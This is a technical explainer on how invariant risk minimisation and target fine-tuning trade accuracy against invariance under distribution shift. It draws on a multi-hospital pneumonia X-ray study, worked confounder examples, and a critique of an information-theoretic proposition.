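# Invariant risk minimisation and fine-tuning under distribution shift: the trade-off between accuracy and invariance

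## The prediction problem and the two approaches

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and fine-tuning are two ways to prepare a machine-learning model for data unlike its training data. A model that detects disease in X-rays may work well in the hospitals that supplied its training images but less well in others, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and diagnostic practices. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. IRM looks for relationships between inputs and outcome that hold in every training hospital, in the hope that they also hold elsewhere, but it can discard useful information. Fine-tuning fits the model to whatever predicts well in the new hospital's records, but those records may not exist, and the resulting model may rely on patterns that don't hold in other hospitals.

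### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a case that shows most of the difficulties at once. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. They trained a neural network on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia, then tested it on new images from those two and on images from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

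Much of that 0.931 AUC probably came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

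They then tested the explanation directly by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different splits between the two. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and dropped to 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough, but all four unbalanced training sets led to a lower score there than the balanced one.

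### The vocabulary, applied to the case

A **domain** is a source of data with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. Here each hospital system is a domain, $X$ is the X-ray and $Y$ records whether the patient's report indicates pneumonia. Many papers say "environment", hence the letter $e$. The **risk** of a predictor $f$ in a domain is its expected loss,

$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}^e[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

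where $\ell$ is a penalty for a bad prediction: in this case, the average penalty per patient at one hospital.

**Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) is ordinary training. The developer pools the images from both hospitals and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on the pool. This objective does not distinguish a lung shadow from a clue to the hospital, so the predictor will use the clue if that lowers the average loss.

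An **invariant predictor** rests on features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every domain considered. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced IRM, define it through a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the raw image into features. The predictor is invariant if one and the same classifier on top of $\Phi$ is optimal in every domain. For the usual loss functions this means that

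$$\mathbb{E}^{e}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]=\mathbb{E}^{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$$

for every pair of domains and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. If a certain shadow on the lung meant the same probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, at the NIH and everywhere else, a predictor that used only the shadow would be invariant.

An **unstable feature** has a relationship with the outcome that changes between domains. For example, radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and these tokens often appeared in the X-rays in ways specific to the hospital. The token therefore helped predict pneumonia in the pooled data, because it distinguished a hospital with a lot of pneumonia from one with very little. That relationship does not hold at a third hospital. Papers often call such features spurious, which is slightly misleading because the token was informative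 in the pooled data.

A **hidden confounder** is an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. Severity of illness is a plausible one here. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and very ill patients may also be more likely to have pneumonia. The image files contain no severity score. But any trace of the portable scanner in the picture is a **proxy** for severity, an observed variable that carries information about an unobserved one. What the image reveals about pneumonia only by way of severity is *confounded information*. (Zech and colleagues had no detailed patient records, so they could not confirm that severity was behind the pattern.)

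A proxy that works in one hospital may or may not work in the next. All the Indiana images came from outpatients, so the marks of a portable scanner would have been little help in telling patients apart there. In another hospital with a similar mix of ward and walk-in patients, the same marks might remain useful for years.

### Shifts in the inputs, the outcome and the link between them

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) lists five formulas, three of which cover most of what can differ between two domains.

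*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P^e(X)\neq P^{e'}(X)$. For example, Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH's were 47, and an older population yields different X-rays. Authors who rely on covariate shift usually also assume that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same.

*Label shift* is a change in how common the outcome is, $P^e(Y)\neq P^{e'}(Y)$, such as a pneumonia rate of 34.2% in one environment and 1.2% in another. Analyses usually also assume that the disease looks the same wherever it occurs, so that $P(X\mid Y)$ does not change.

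*Concept shift* is a change in what a given input implies about the outcome, $P^e(Y\mid X)\neq P^{e'}(Y\mid X)$. The pneumonia data probably contain an example, because the labelling software for Mount Sinai counted a patient as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one behind the NIH and Indiana labels. The same X-ray could therefore count as pneumonia in one data set and as healthy in another.

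The shifts rarely occur alone. Suppose that a certain lung shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow then has pneumonia with a probability of about 72% at Mount Sinai but about 6% at the NIH, because the disease is much rarer at the NIH. $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between the hospitals even though the biology is the same, so the shadow fails the condition for an invariant predictor. The model can still rank patients correctly within either hospital, but its probabilities will be badly off. Zech and colleagues found this when they moved a model from one hospital to the other, with calibration slopes, ideally 1, ranging from 0.047 to 10.4. A hidden confounder makes the problem worse because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, a difference in its distribution between domains can change the inputs,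 the outcome and the relationship between them together.

### Safety in unseen domains, accuracy in a known one

IRM and target fine-tuning answer different questions. The goal that Arjovsky and colleagues set is a low risk in the worst domain that might occur,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes domains from which nobody has collected data. No one can compute that maximum, so IRM works towards it indirectly, by seeking a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every *training* domain.

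Target fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples from the target domain $T$, solely to achieve a low $R^T(f)$. If marks of a portable scanner predict pneumonia at the target hospital, a model that uses them has a lower risk there and so counts as better, however it performs at other hospitals.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, make the same point about evaluation. Once labelled target data are available, they judge a method by its performance on the target domain rather than its worst-case performance over a class of possible domains, and they compare it with rivals such as a model trained on the target data alone. They add that guarding against the worst case may then reduce performance on the target domain.

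A direct comparison of the two approaches is uneven because they use different data. IRM trains on labelled examples from several known domains and sees no target data, whereas target fine-tuning starts with a trained model and uses labelled examples from the target domain. If the fine-tuned model performs better on the target, the extra labels may explain the entire difference. A fairer baseline for IRM is ERM trained on the same domains. Fine-tuning an IRM model and an ERM model on the same target labels would test whether invariance still helps once such labels are available.

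### How much is known about the target

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sorts learning problems by which labelled and unlabelled data the method receives. The scheme gives four cases if we extend it to distinguish having a few target labels from having many.

| Available from the target domain | Common name | At a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Domain generalisation | Install the model as it is |
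| Inputs without labels | Unsupervised domain adaptation | Use its X-rays, without diagnoses |
| A few labelled examples | Supervised domain adaptation | Choose between models, reset a threshold |
| Many labelled examples | Supervised adaptation or transfer learning | Fine-tune fully, or train a local model |

Without data from the target domain, a method must assume that some regularity in the training domains also holds there, and this assumption cannot be tested until the model is in use.

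Unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital are of limited help. They reveal $P(X)$, which reflects the hospital's scanners and mix of patients, but two hospitals could produce identical images and attach different diagnoses to them. Kostin and colleagues cite results showing that adaptation is provably hard when nothing restricts how far source and target may differ, and reports of causal methods that flipped the labels when their assumptions failed.

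A few target labels can be enough to choose between ready-made models, but the number needed depends on how much the models differ in target risk. In the linear regression problem that Kostin and colleagues analyse, the number of labels needed to pick the better of two candidates reliably is inversely proportional to the gap between their target risks, so halving the gap doubles the number. A few labels can also be enough to reset a decision threshold, because it is a single number. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) reset the thresholds of models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from their health records, at four hospital trusts of the British National Health Service. They had tuned each model to catch 85% of cases. Models used unchanged at another of the trusts caught 67% on average. Resetting the threshold on local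 data raised this to 79%, though the researchers used many more local patients than they needed to set a single number.

When labels are plentiful, training a model only on local data can compete with fine-tuning. At the three trusts with more than 10,000 patients each, the fine-tuned models of Yang and colleagues averaged AUCs of 0.873, 0.889 and 0.870, while models trained only on local data averaged 0.878, 0.902 and 0.893. Fine-tuning did better only at the smallest trust, which had 1,177 patients, with an AUC of 0.925 against 0.902, and that difference is within the uncertainty.

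A study can also belong to a different case than it appears to. Every training method has settings that the researcher must choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. A researcher who trains without target data but picks the settings that give the best accuracy on labelled target examples has still used target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

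### Two meanings of fine-tuning

In the literature, "fine-tuning" often means adapting a pretrained network to a task without using any data from the target domain. Few developers train an image model from scratch. They start from a network pretrained on a large general collection, such as the ImageNet database of everyday photographs, and continue training on the task at hand. Zech and colleagues built their pneumonia model this way, using only X-rays from the training hospitals for the continued training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise fine-tuned a pretrained network on the training domains for most of their image data sets and kept the test domain hidden. Their ERM and IRM models are both "fine-tuned" in this sense.

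*Source fine-tuning* is a better name for that practice. It belongs with domain generalisation because, unlike target fine-tuning, it does not require target labels. Source fine-tuning is ERM with a good initialisation, so a result that favours it over IRM is not evidence about the value of target data.

Some papers use "fine-tuning" in other senses. The survey by Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), *Domain Generalization*, uses it for adaptation with unlabelled target data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses it for training that makes models for tissue slides less dependent on the hospital the slides came from, which is nearly the opposite of fitting a model to one hospital. From here on, "target fine-tuning" means further training on labelled target examples.

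### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and worst-domain accuracy

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new data from the training domains. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data from a domain absent from training; benchmarks commonly hold out each domain in turn and average the results. *Worst-domain accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the domains tested. It is a measurable but weak proxy for $R^{\mathrm{OOD}}$, because it covers only those domains. Medical studies mostly report AUC instead of the share of correct predictions, but AUC can be measured in the same three ways.

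The pneumonia model did no worse at Indiana, the out-of-distribution hospital, than at either of the two hospitals that supplied its training data. Its AUC was 0.815 at Indiana and lowest at the NIH, at 0.733. The loss out of distribution appears large only when Indiana is compared with the pooled in-distribution test set, where the AUC was 0.931.

An out-of-distribution score should also be compared with the score of a model trained on the target data. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained a model to predict sepsis on eICU, a collection of American intensive-care records. It scored an AUC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, a second American collection, where a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824. Because the eICU model scored higher on MIMIC than on eICU, only the comparison with the local model showed that it fell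 0.055 short.

The *accuracy-invariance trade-off* is the predictive accuracy a model loses in some domains in return for stable behaviour across all of them. It can be measured by comparing two models on the same domain, one trained for invariance and one not. Comparing one model's accuracy across two hospitals is not enough, because the second hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose. The trade-off can also be measured by varying the strength of the invariance penalty. In one text-classification test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a stronger IRM penalty cut the model's sensitivity to actors' names by two thirds, while out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 0.745 to 0.704.

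## Why an invariant predictor can be less accurate

An invariant predictor loses accuracy when the features it ignores would have improved its predictions in the domain where it is used. A small linear model shows how large the loss can be.

### A worked example

Suppose that

$$Y=X+U,\qquad Z=aU+N,$$

where $X$, $U$ and $N$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives $X$ and $Z$ as inputs but never $U$. $X$ is a cause of the outcome $Y$. $U$ is a hidden confounder, because it influences both the outcome and the input $Z$, and $Z$ is a proxy for it. The number $a$ sets the strength of the link between $U$ and $Z$, and it is the only thing that differs between domains.

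In the pneumonia case, $U$ could stand for severity of illness and $Z$ for the marks of a portable scanner. Then $a$ is large at a hospital that reserves portable scanners for its sickest patients, zero at one that uses them for everybody, and negative at one that sends its sickest patients to a room with a fixed scanner.

The linear predictors worth considering have the form $X+bZ$, since $X$ is independent of $U$ and $Z$ and its best coefficient is therefore always 1. The error on a single case is $Y-X-bZ=(1-ab)U-bN$, so the mean squared error is

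$$R^a(b)=(1-ab)^2+b^2.$$

The first term comes from the part of $U$ that the proxy misses or overshoots. The second is the noise that $Z$ adds.

The predictor that uses only $X$ has $b=0$ and an error of 1 for every $a$. It is invariant in IRM's sense because $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=X$ in every domain. Adding $Z$ breaks the invariance because the best coefficient on $Z$, $a/(1+a^2)$, depends on the domain. It is 0.5 at $a=1$, 0.4 at $a=2$ and 0.3 at $a=3$, so no single predictor that uses both inputs is optimal in all three domains.

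Now suppose the training data come in equal amounts from $a=1$, $a=2$ and $a=3$. ERM minimises the average of $R^a(b)$ over the three, which gives

$$b=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(a)}{1+\operatorname{mean}(a^2)}=\frac{2}{1+14/3}=\frac{6}{17}\approx 0.35.$$

The mean squared errors in these domains and a few others are:

| Domain | Invariant predictor | Pooled ERM | Best possible in that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
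| $a=-2$ | 1 | 3.03 | 0.20 |
| $a=0$ | 1 | 1.12 | 1 |
| $a=1$ (training) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| $a=2$ (training) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| $a=3$ (training) | 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| $a=6$ | 1 | 1.37 | 0.03 |

At $a=2$ the invariant predictor's error is nearly five times that of ERM, entirely because ERM uses confounded information that the invariant predictor ignores. At $a=-2$ the proxy is equally informative, but ERM adds a correction where it should subtract one, so its error is three times that of the invariant predictor.

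The failure at $a=6$ is less obvious, because $Z$ measures $U$ much better there than in any training domain. But ERM still multiplies $Z$ by $6/17$, so it overshoots. The same problem could occur if a laboratory started to report a test in smaller units.

ERM has the lower error for $a$ between about 0.18 and 5.48, a range that extends well beyond the training domains. Whether to use it depends on how likely the link is to break or reverse. If the target domain is either $a=2$ or $a=-2$, ERM has the lower expected error when the probability of $a=-2$ is below 28%.

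We can't tell from unlabelled target inputs which of the two it is. $Z$ is independent of $X$ and has variance $a^2+1$, so $a=2$ and $a=-2$ produce the same distribution of inputs. Labelled examples distinguish the two cases, because the covariance between $Y$ and $Z$ equals $a$.

The effect of training for invariance also depends on the training domains. In this model, it changes the result only if the average of $a$ over the training data is not zero. With equal amounts of data from $a=2$ and $a=-2$, the average is zero, so ERM gives $Z$ no weight and already returns the invariant predictor.

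### Worst-case optimality

The invariant predictor's constant error is an advantage if nothing limits $a$. For any $b$ other than 0, $R^a(b)$ grows without limit as $a$ does, so every linear predictor that uses $Z$ has an infinite worst-case error, compared with 1 for $X$ alone. Nonlinear predictors can't have a worst-case error below 1 either if $a=0$ is possible. In that domain $Z$ is pure noise, so no function of $X$ and $Z$ can predict any of $U$, and the error is at least the variance of $U$, which is 1.

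Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result, which Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, restate. Let $C$ be the direct causes of $Y$ and $W$ the remaining inputs. The predictor $f_{\text{causal}}(C)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C]$ then satisfies

$$f_{\text{causal}}\in\arg\min_f\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f(C,W))^2\big],$$

where $f$ may use every input and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions produced by shifts that leave the mechanism behind $Y$ unchanged. The theorem assumes additive noise and no unmeasured confounding between the causes and the outcome.

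The reasoning is the same as in the example. One of the permitted shifts cuts every link between the noise in $Y$ and the inputs $W$. Under that shift, no predictor can improve on the causal predictor, which uses only the causes of $Y$ and performs equally well under every other permitted shift.

The result depends on how large $\mathcal{P}$ is. If $a$ can only lie between 1 and 3, the predictor $X+Z/2$ has a worst-case error of 0.5, half that of $X$ alone. No predictor can do better, because 0.5 is the lowest possible error at $a=1$. Whenever $a$ is bounded above, and bounded below by a positive number, some predictor that uses $Z$ has a lower worst-case error than $X$ alone. Zuo and Wang cite Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2021) for the general point that other predictors can be more accurate than the causal one when shifts have bounded strength.

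A developer who drops a proxy to guard against the worst case is therefore assuming that the proxy's link to the hidden cause could vanish, reverse or be arbitrarily strong. Uncertainty about the link's strength within a known positive range doesn't justify dropping the proxy.

### When the hidden cause itself shifts

So far $U$ has had the same distribution in every domain, and only its link to the proxy has changed. Often the distribution of $U$ also differs between domains, as when one hospital has sicker patients than another. In that case, even a predictor based on real causes can lose its invariance.

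To see why, start with the probability of an outcome $y$ given an observed cause $x$ in domain $e$, and sum over the possible values of the hidden cause:

$$P_e(y\mid x)=\sum_u P_e(y,u\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P_e(u\mid x).$$

The factor $P(y\mid x,u)$ has no subscript because the mechanism that produces the outcome is the same in every domain. But $P_e(u\mid x)$, the distribution of the hidden cause among cases with the same $x$, has a subscript because it can differ between domains. When it does, $P_e(y\mid x)$ generally differs too.

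For example, suppose patients with a certain lung shadow have a 60% chance of pneumonia if they are severely ill and a 20% chance otherwise, at every hospital. The shadow then implies a 40% chance of pneumonia at a hospital where half of the patients with the shadow are severely ill, but a 24% chance where only a tenth are. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, written as an average of $P(Y\mid X,U)$ over the hidden confounder.

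In the worked example, suppose that the mean of $U$ rises from 0 to 2 in the domain $a=2$. The correct prediction from $X$ alone is now $X+2$. The predictor $X$ has an error of $\mathbb{E}[U^2]=1+2^2=5$, while pooled ERM has an error of

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{17}\right)^2\times 5+\left(\tfrac{6}{17}\right)^2\approx 0.56.$$

ERM does so much better because the proxy moves with the hidden cause. The mean of $Z$ rises by 4, and ERM adds $6/17$ of that, about 1.4, to its predictions, which makes up most of the missing 2.

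The worst-case argument for $X$ also fails here, because the error of the $X$-only predictor has no upper limit if the mean of $U$ can take any value. A few labelled target examples would remove much of the added error, since adding the constant 2 to the predictor brings its error back to 1. But a model that also uses $Z$, fitted to this domain, could reach an error of 0.20.

When the proxy's relationship to the hidden cause $U$ is reversed, using the proxy increases the error caused by a shift in $U$. With the mean of $U$ at 2 and $a=-2$, ERM has an error of 14.7, compared with 5 for a predictor that uses $X$ alone.

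### How much disruption a proxy can survive

Zuo and Wang simulated a similar model to find out when a proxy stops being worth using. In the letters of the worked example, their model is

$$Y=U+X+\varepsilon,\qquad Z=U-X+\eta,$$

with $U$, $X$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ independent and standard normal. $Z$ is again a proxy for the hidden $U$, but now it also depends on $X$. They created domains by changing one variable at a time by an amount $\delta$ between 0 and 4. They moved the mean of $U$ by $\delta$, or added noise of variance $\delta^2$ to $X$ or to $Z$.

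For each kind of shift, they pooled 20 training domains of 100 observations and fitted two least-squares models, one on $X$ alone and one on $X$ and the proxy. They tested both models on new domains and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The model with the proxy had the lower error however far they moved the mean of $U$ and however much noise they added to $X$. The model on $X$ alone had the lower error only when they added enough noise to the proxy.

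They also derived the difference between the two errors exactly. Let $b$ be the fitted coefficient on $Z$, which lies between 0 and 1, let $s_X$ and $s_Z$ be the standard deviations of the inputs in the test domain, and let $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean of $U$ in the test domain and in the pooled training data. The error without the proxy minus the error with it is

$$\Delta=2b-b^2\,(s_Z^2-s_X^2)+b(2-b)(\mu-\mu_0)^2.$$

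The proxy helps when $\Delta$ is positive. The last term of $\Delta$ is never negative, so a shift in the mean of the hidden cause can only make the proxy more useful. Noise in $X$ doesn't change $\Delta$, because it raises $s_X^2$ and $s_Z^2$ by the same amount. The model takes $X$ as an input, so it can correct for the contribution of $X$ to $Z$. Noise added directly to $Z$ raises only $s_Z^2$, and enough of it makes $\Delta$ negative.

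With $b=1/2$, the best coefficient when nothing has shifted, using the proxy reduces accuracy once the added noise has a standard deviation above about 1.4, compared with 1 for the original noise in $Z$. If the mean of $U$ has also moved by 2, the threshold rises to about 3.7. A model trained on domains with noisier proxies has a smaller $b$ and tolerates more added noise.

None of these shifts reverses the sign of the proxy's link to the hidden cause, the change that harmed ERM most in the worked example. The simulation therefore covers only proxies whose link weakens, and its thresholds would be too generous for proxies whose link can reverse.

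Shifts in the mean of $U$ also cause trouble for methods that look for invariant inputs. Zuo and Wang show that if the mean of $U$ in domain $e$ is $\mu_e$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid X]=X+\mu_e,\qquad \mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid X,Z]=\tfrac{1}{2}(3X+Z+\mu_e).$$

Both change with $\mu_e$, and no other subset of the inputs is invariant either. A method that insists on invariance may then discard all the inputs and predict the average outcome for everyone, which gives a higher error than $X$ alone in every domain. Zuo and Wang saw such a collapse in the invariance-based baseline of their study of bike-sharing data. (Their own method uses unlabelled target inputs to decide which variables to keep, though they prove that those inputs don't always contain the answer.)

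### An information-theoretic account, and an error in it

Reddy and colleagues looked for a general rule behind examples like these. They used mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$ and is zero only if the two are independent. The conditional version, $I(A;B\mid C)$, measures this reduction among cases that share a value of $C$, averaged over the values of $C$.

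Let $F=\phi(X)$ be the features that a model extracts from its inputs, $\hat Y$ the prediction it computes from them and $E$ the domain. Since $\hat Y$ depends only on $F$,

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid\hat Y),$$

where the subtracted term, the *residual*, is information in the features that the prediction leaves unused. The chain rule for mutual information then gives two ways to bring in the domain:

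$$I(F;Y)=I(F;Y\mid E)+I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid F),$$
$$I(F;Y)=I(F;Y\mid E)+I(F;E)-I(F;E\mid Y).$$

Reddy and colleagues average the two and obtain

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(F;Y\mid E)+\tfrac12\big[I(Y;E)+I(F;E)-I(Y;E\mid F)-I(F;E\mid Y)\big]-I(F;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

They name the terms as follows:

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $I(F;Y\mid E)$ | Conditional informativeness | How well the features predict the outcome within a domain |
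| $I(Y;E)$ | Label shift | How much outcome rates differ between domains |
| $I(F;E)$ | Feature shift | How much the features differ between domains |
| $I(Y;E\mid F)$ | Concept shift | How much the meaning of a given feature value differs between domains |
| $I(F;E\mid Y)$ | Variation | How much the features differ between domains among cases with the same outcome |

This decomposition is correct and useful for describing the trade-off. For a yes-or-no outcome, IRM's condition on the representation amounts to zero concept shift. Dropping an unstable feature can remove the concept shift, but it can also lower the conditional informativeness. In the worked example, $X$ alone provides an average of 0.5 bits of information about $Y$ within the three training domains, compared with about 1.6 bits for $X$ and $Z$ together.

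However, $I(Y;\hat Y)$ can be high even when accuracy is low. A classifier that gets every yes-or-no answer wrong has as much mutual information with the outcome as one that gets every answer right. The measure would therefore miss the most serious danger of an unstable feature, that its relationship with the outcome can reverse in a new domain.

Reddy and colleagues then make a stronger claim, their Proposition 4.2. They assume that a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the outcome, that its distribution shifts between domains, and that either the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. Under these conditions, they write, the four terms in the brackets cancel:

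$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(F;Y\mid E)-I(F;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

They conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each domain. The proof for the case where the inputs cause the outcome relies on two inequalities, $I(F;E\mid Y)\ge I(F;E)$ and $I(Y;E)\ge I(Y;E\mid F)$. But subtracting one of the chain-rule equations above from the other gives

$$I(F;E\mid Y)-I(F;E)=I(Y;E\mid F)-I(Y;E).$$

The first inequality requires the left side to be zero or more, and the second requires the right side to be zero or less. Both can hold only if both sides are zero, which is what the proposition was meant to prove. The proof for the opposite causal direction reverses both inequalities and has the same problem.

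Reddy and colleagues justify the inequalities with a causal graph, by checking whether conditioning on a variable opens or blocks a path between two others. Such a graph can show that two variables are independent, but it can't in general show which of two nonzero amounts of information is larger.

A small counterexample confirms that the proposition is false. In it, two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, but everybody at one is severely ill and nobody at the other is. A lung shadow appears in three quarters of severely ill patients and one quarter of the others. A patient has the disease exactly when they are severely ill and have the shadow. Severity is then a hidden confounder whose distribution shifts between the hospitals, and the shadow is a cause of the disease.

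Suppose the model predicts disease whenever it sees the shadow, so the residual is zero. Its prediction carries 0.549 bits of information about the outcome, but the proposition gives only 0.406 bits. The inequality between label shift (0.549 bits) and concept shift (0.406 bits) holds, but the one between variation (0.046 bits) and feature shift (0.189 bits) fails.

The paper's estimates are also inconsistent. The two sides of the identity should be equal, but for the hospital readmission data the left side comes to 0.010 and the right side to 1.964. The estimated concept shift in those data is 2.032, but a yes-or-no outcome can't carry more than one bit of information. At least some of these estimates must be wrong, so they can't support the proposition.

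The proposition remains in later versions. In *When Shifts Happen*, their slides for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues present the same inequalities and call the result Theorem 2. In the abstract published by the conference, they still say they prove that generalisation requires relationships specific to each domain. They also reuse the equation in a follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*.

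The equation can still be roughly right in practice. Its error is the difference between concept shift and label shift, which is small if the domain carries little information about the outcome. Reddy and colleagues report that the bracketed terms nearly cancel for many of the models they trained. But we also have less reason to worry about invariance when domains differ that little.

They also claim that adding proxies for the hidden confounder increases conditional informativeness and reduces concept shift. The first claim follows from the chain rule whenever the proxy adds information within a domain. For the second, they argue that conditioning "usually reduces mutual information", so there can be exceptions. The second claim also depends on their model, in which the domain changes only the distribution of the hidden confounder. In the worked example, where the domain changes the proxy's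 link instead, $X$ alone has no concept shift and adding $Z$ creates some.

For linear models, the worked example and Zuo and Wang's formula directly establish the case for using proxies, without relying on Proposition 4.2. They also show when proxies do harm.

### Representations with the same distribution in every domain

Some methods use a different kind of invariance, in which a representation $F$ has the same distribution $P_e(F)$ in every domain. Nobody could then tell from the features alone which hospital a patient came from. A classifier trained on these features in one domain is meant to work in another as well.

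*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that learning an invariant representation can fail completely. In its example, source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, and those above $-1/2$ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below $3/2$ have label 1. A classifier that assigns label 1 to everything between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ makes no mistakes in either domain.

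A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input has the same distribution in both domains, uniform between 0 and 1. But each value has opposite labels in the two domains, with values above $1/2$ labelled 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Any classifier on this representation is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and reducing its source error increases its target error.

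That example depends on an unlucky transformation, but differences in outcome rates create a cost that no choice of representation can avoid. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict the outcome equally often in both. When the true rates differ, it has to be wrong in at least one. Zhao and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the sum of the source error $\varepsilon_S$ and the target error $\varepsilon_T$:

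$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(P_S(Y),P_T(Y))-d_{JS}(P_S(F),P_T(F))\big)^2.$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies to yes-or-no outcomes that the input determines, as long as the difference in brackets isn't negative.

For the pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, Zhao and colleagues' bound implies that any classifier using a representation with the same distribution at both hospitals has error rates that add up to at least 0.08. They note that their bound isn't always the tightest, and a simpler argument gives a much higher one here. A classifier's error rate is at least the gap between how often it predicts pneumonia and how often pneumonia occurs. A classifier using such a representation predicts pneumonia equally often at both hospitals,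 so its two error rates add up to at least 0.33. Calling every patient healthy would give a total of 0.354, which the best possible classifier on this representation could lower by at most 0.024.

Zhao and colleagues tested the implication on three collections of handwritten and street-number digits in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. They trained features to prevent a second network from distinguishing source from target. In the four pairings they show, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly fell, as the bound suggests, while source accuracy kept improving. They saw the same pattern with artificially unbalanced data. But the collections differ in more than digit proportions, so the main experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the decline.

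Partial invariance reduces accuracy less than full invariance does. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots every possible representation as a point, with its information about the outcome, $I(Y;F)$, on one axis and its information about the domain, $I(E;F)$, on the other. The ideal representation keeps all the information about the outcome and none about the domain. If the outcome rate differs between domains, no such representation exists.

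Two limits follow from basic properties of mutual information. A representation $F$ that keeps all the information about the outcome $Y$ contains at least as much information about the domain $E$ as the outcome does, so $I(E;F)\ge I(E;Y)$. A representation that contains no information about the domain can keep at most $H(Y)-I(E;Y)$ of the information about the outcome, where $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about $Y$. With equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, $H(Y)$ would be 0.67 bits and $I(E;Y)$ 0.16 bits, so a perfectly invariant representation could keep at most 0.51 bits of information about the outcome.

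Representations on the frontier between these extremes can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. For classification, Zhao and colleagues assume that the input determines both the outcome and the domain, and prove that the set of achievable points is convex. Given two representations, a developer can reach any compromise on the line between them by using one for a random share of cases and the other for the rest. Zhao and colleagues describe part of the achievable set for classification and all of it for regression with squared error. These limits assume unlimited data and perfect training, so a real method may fall well short of them.

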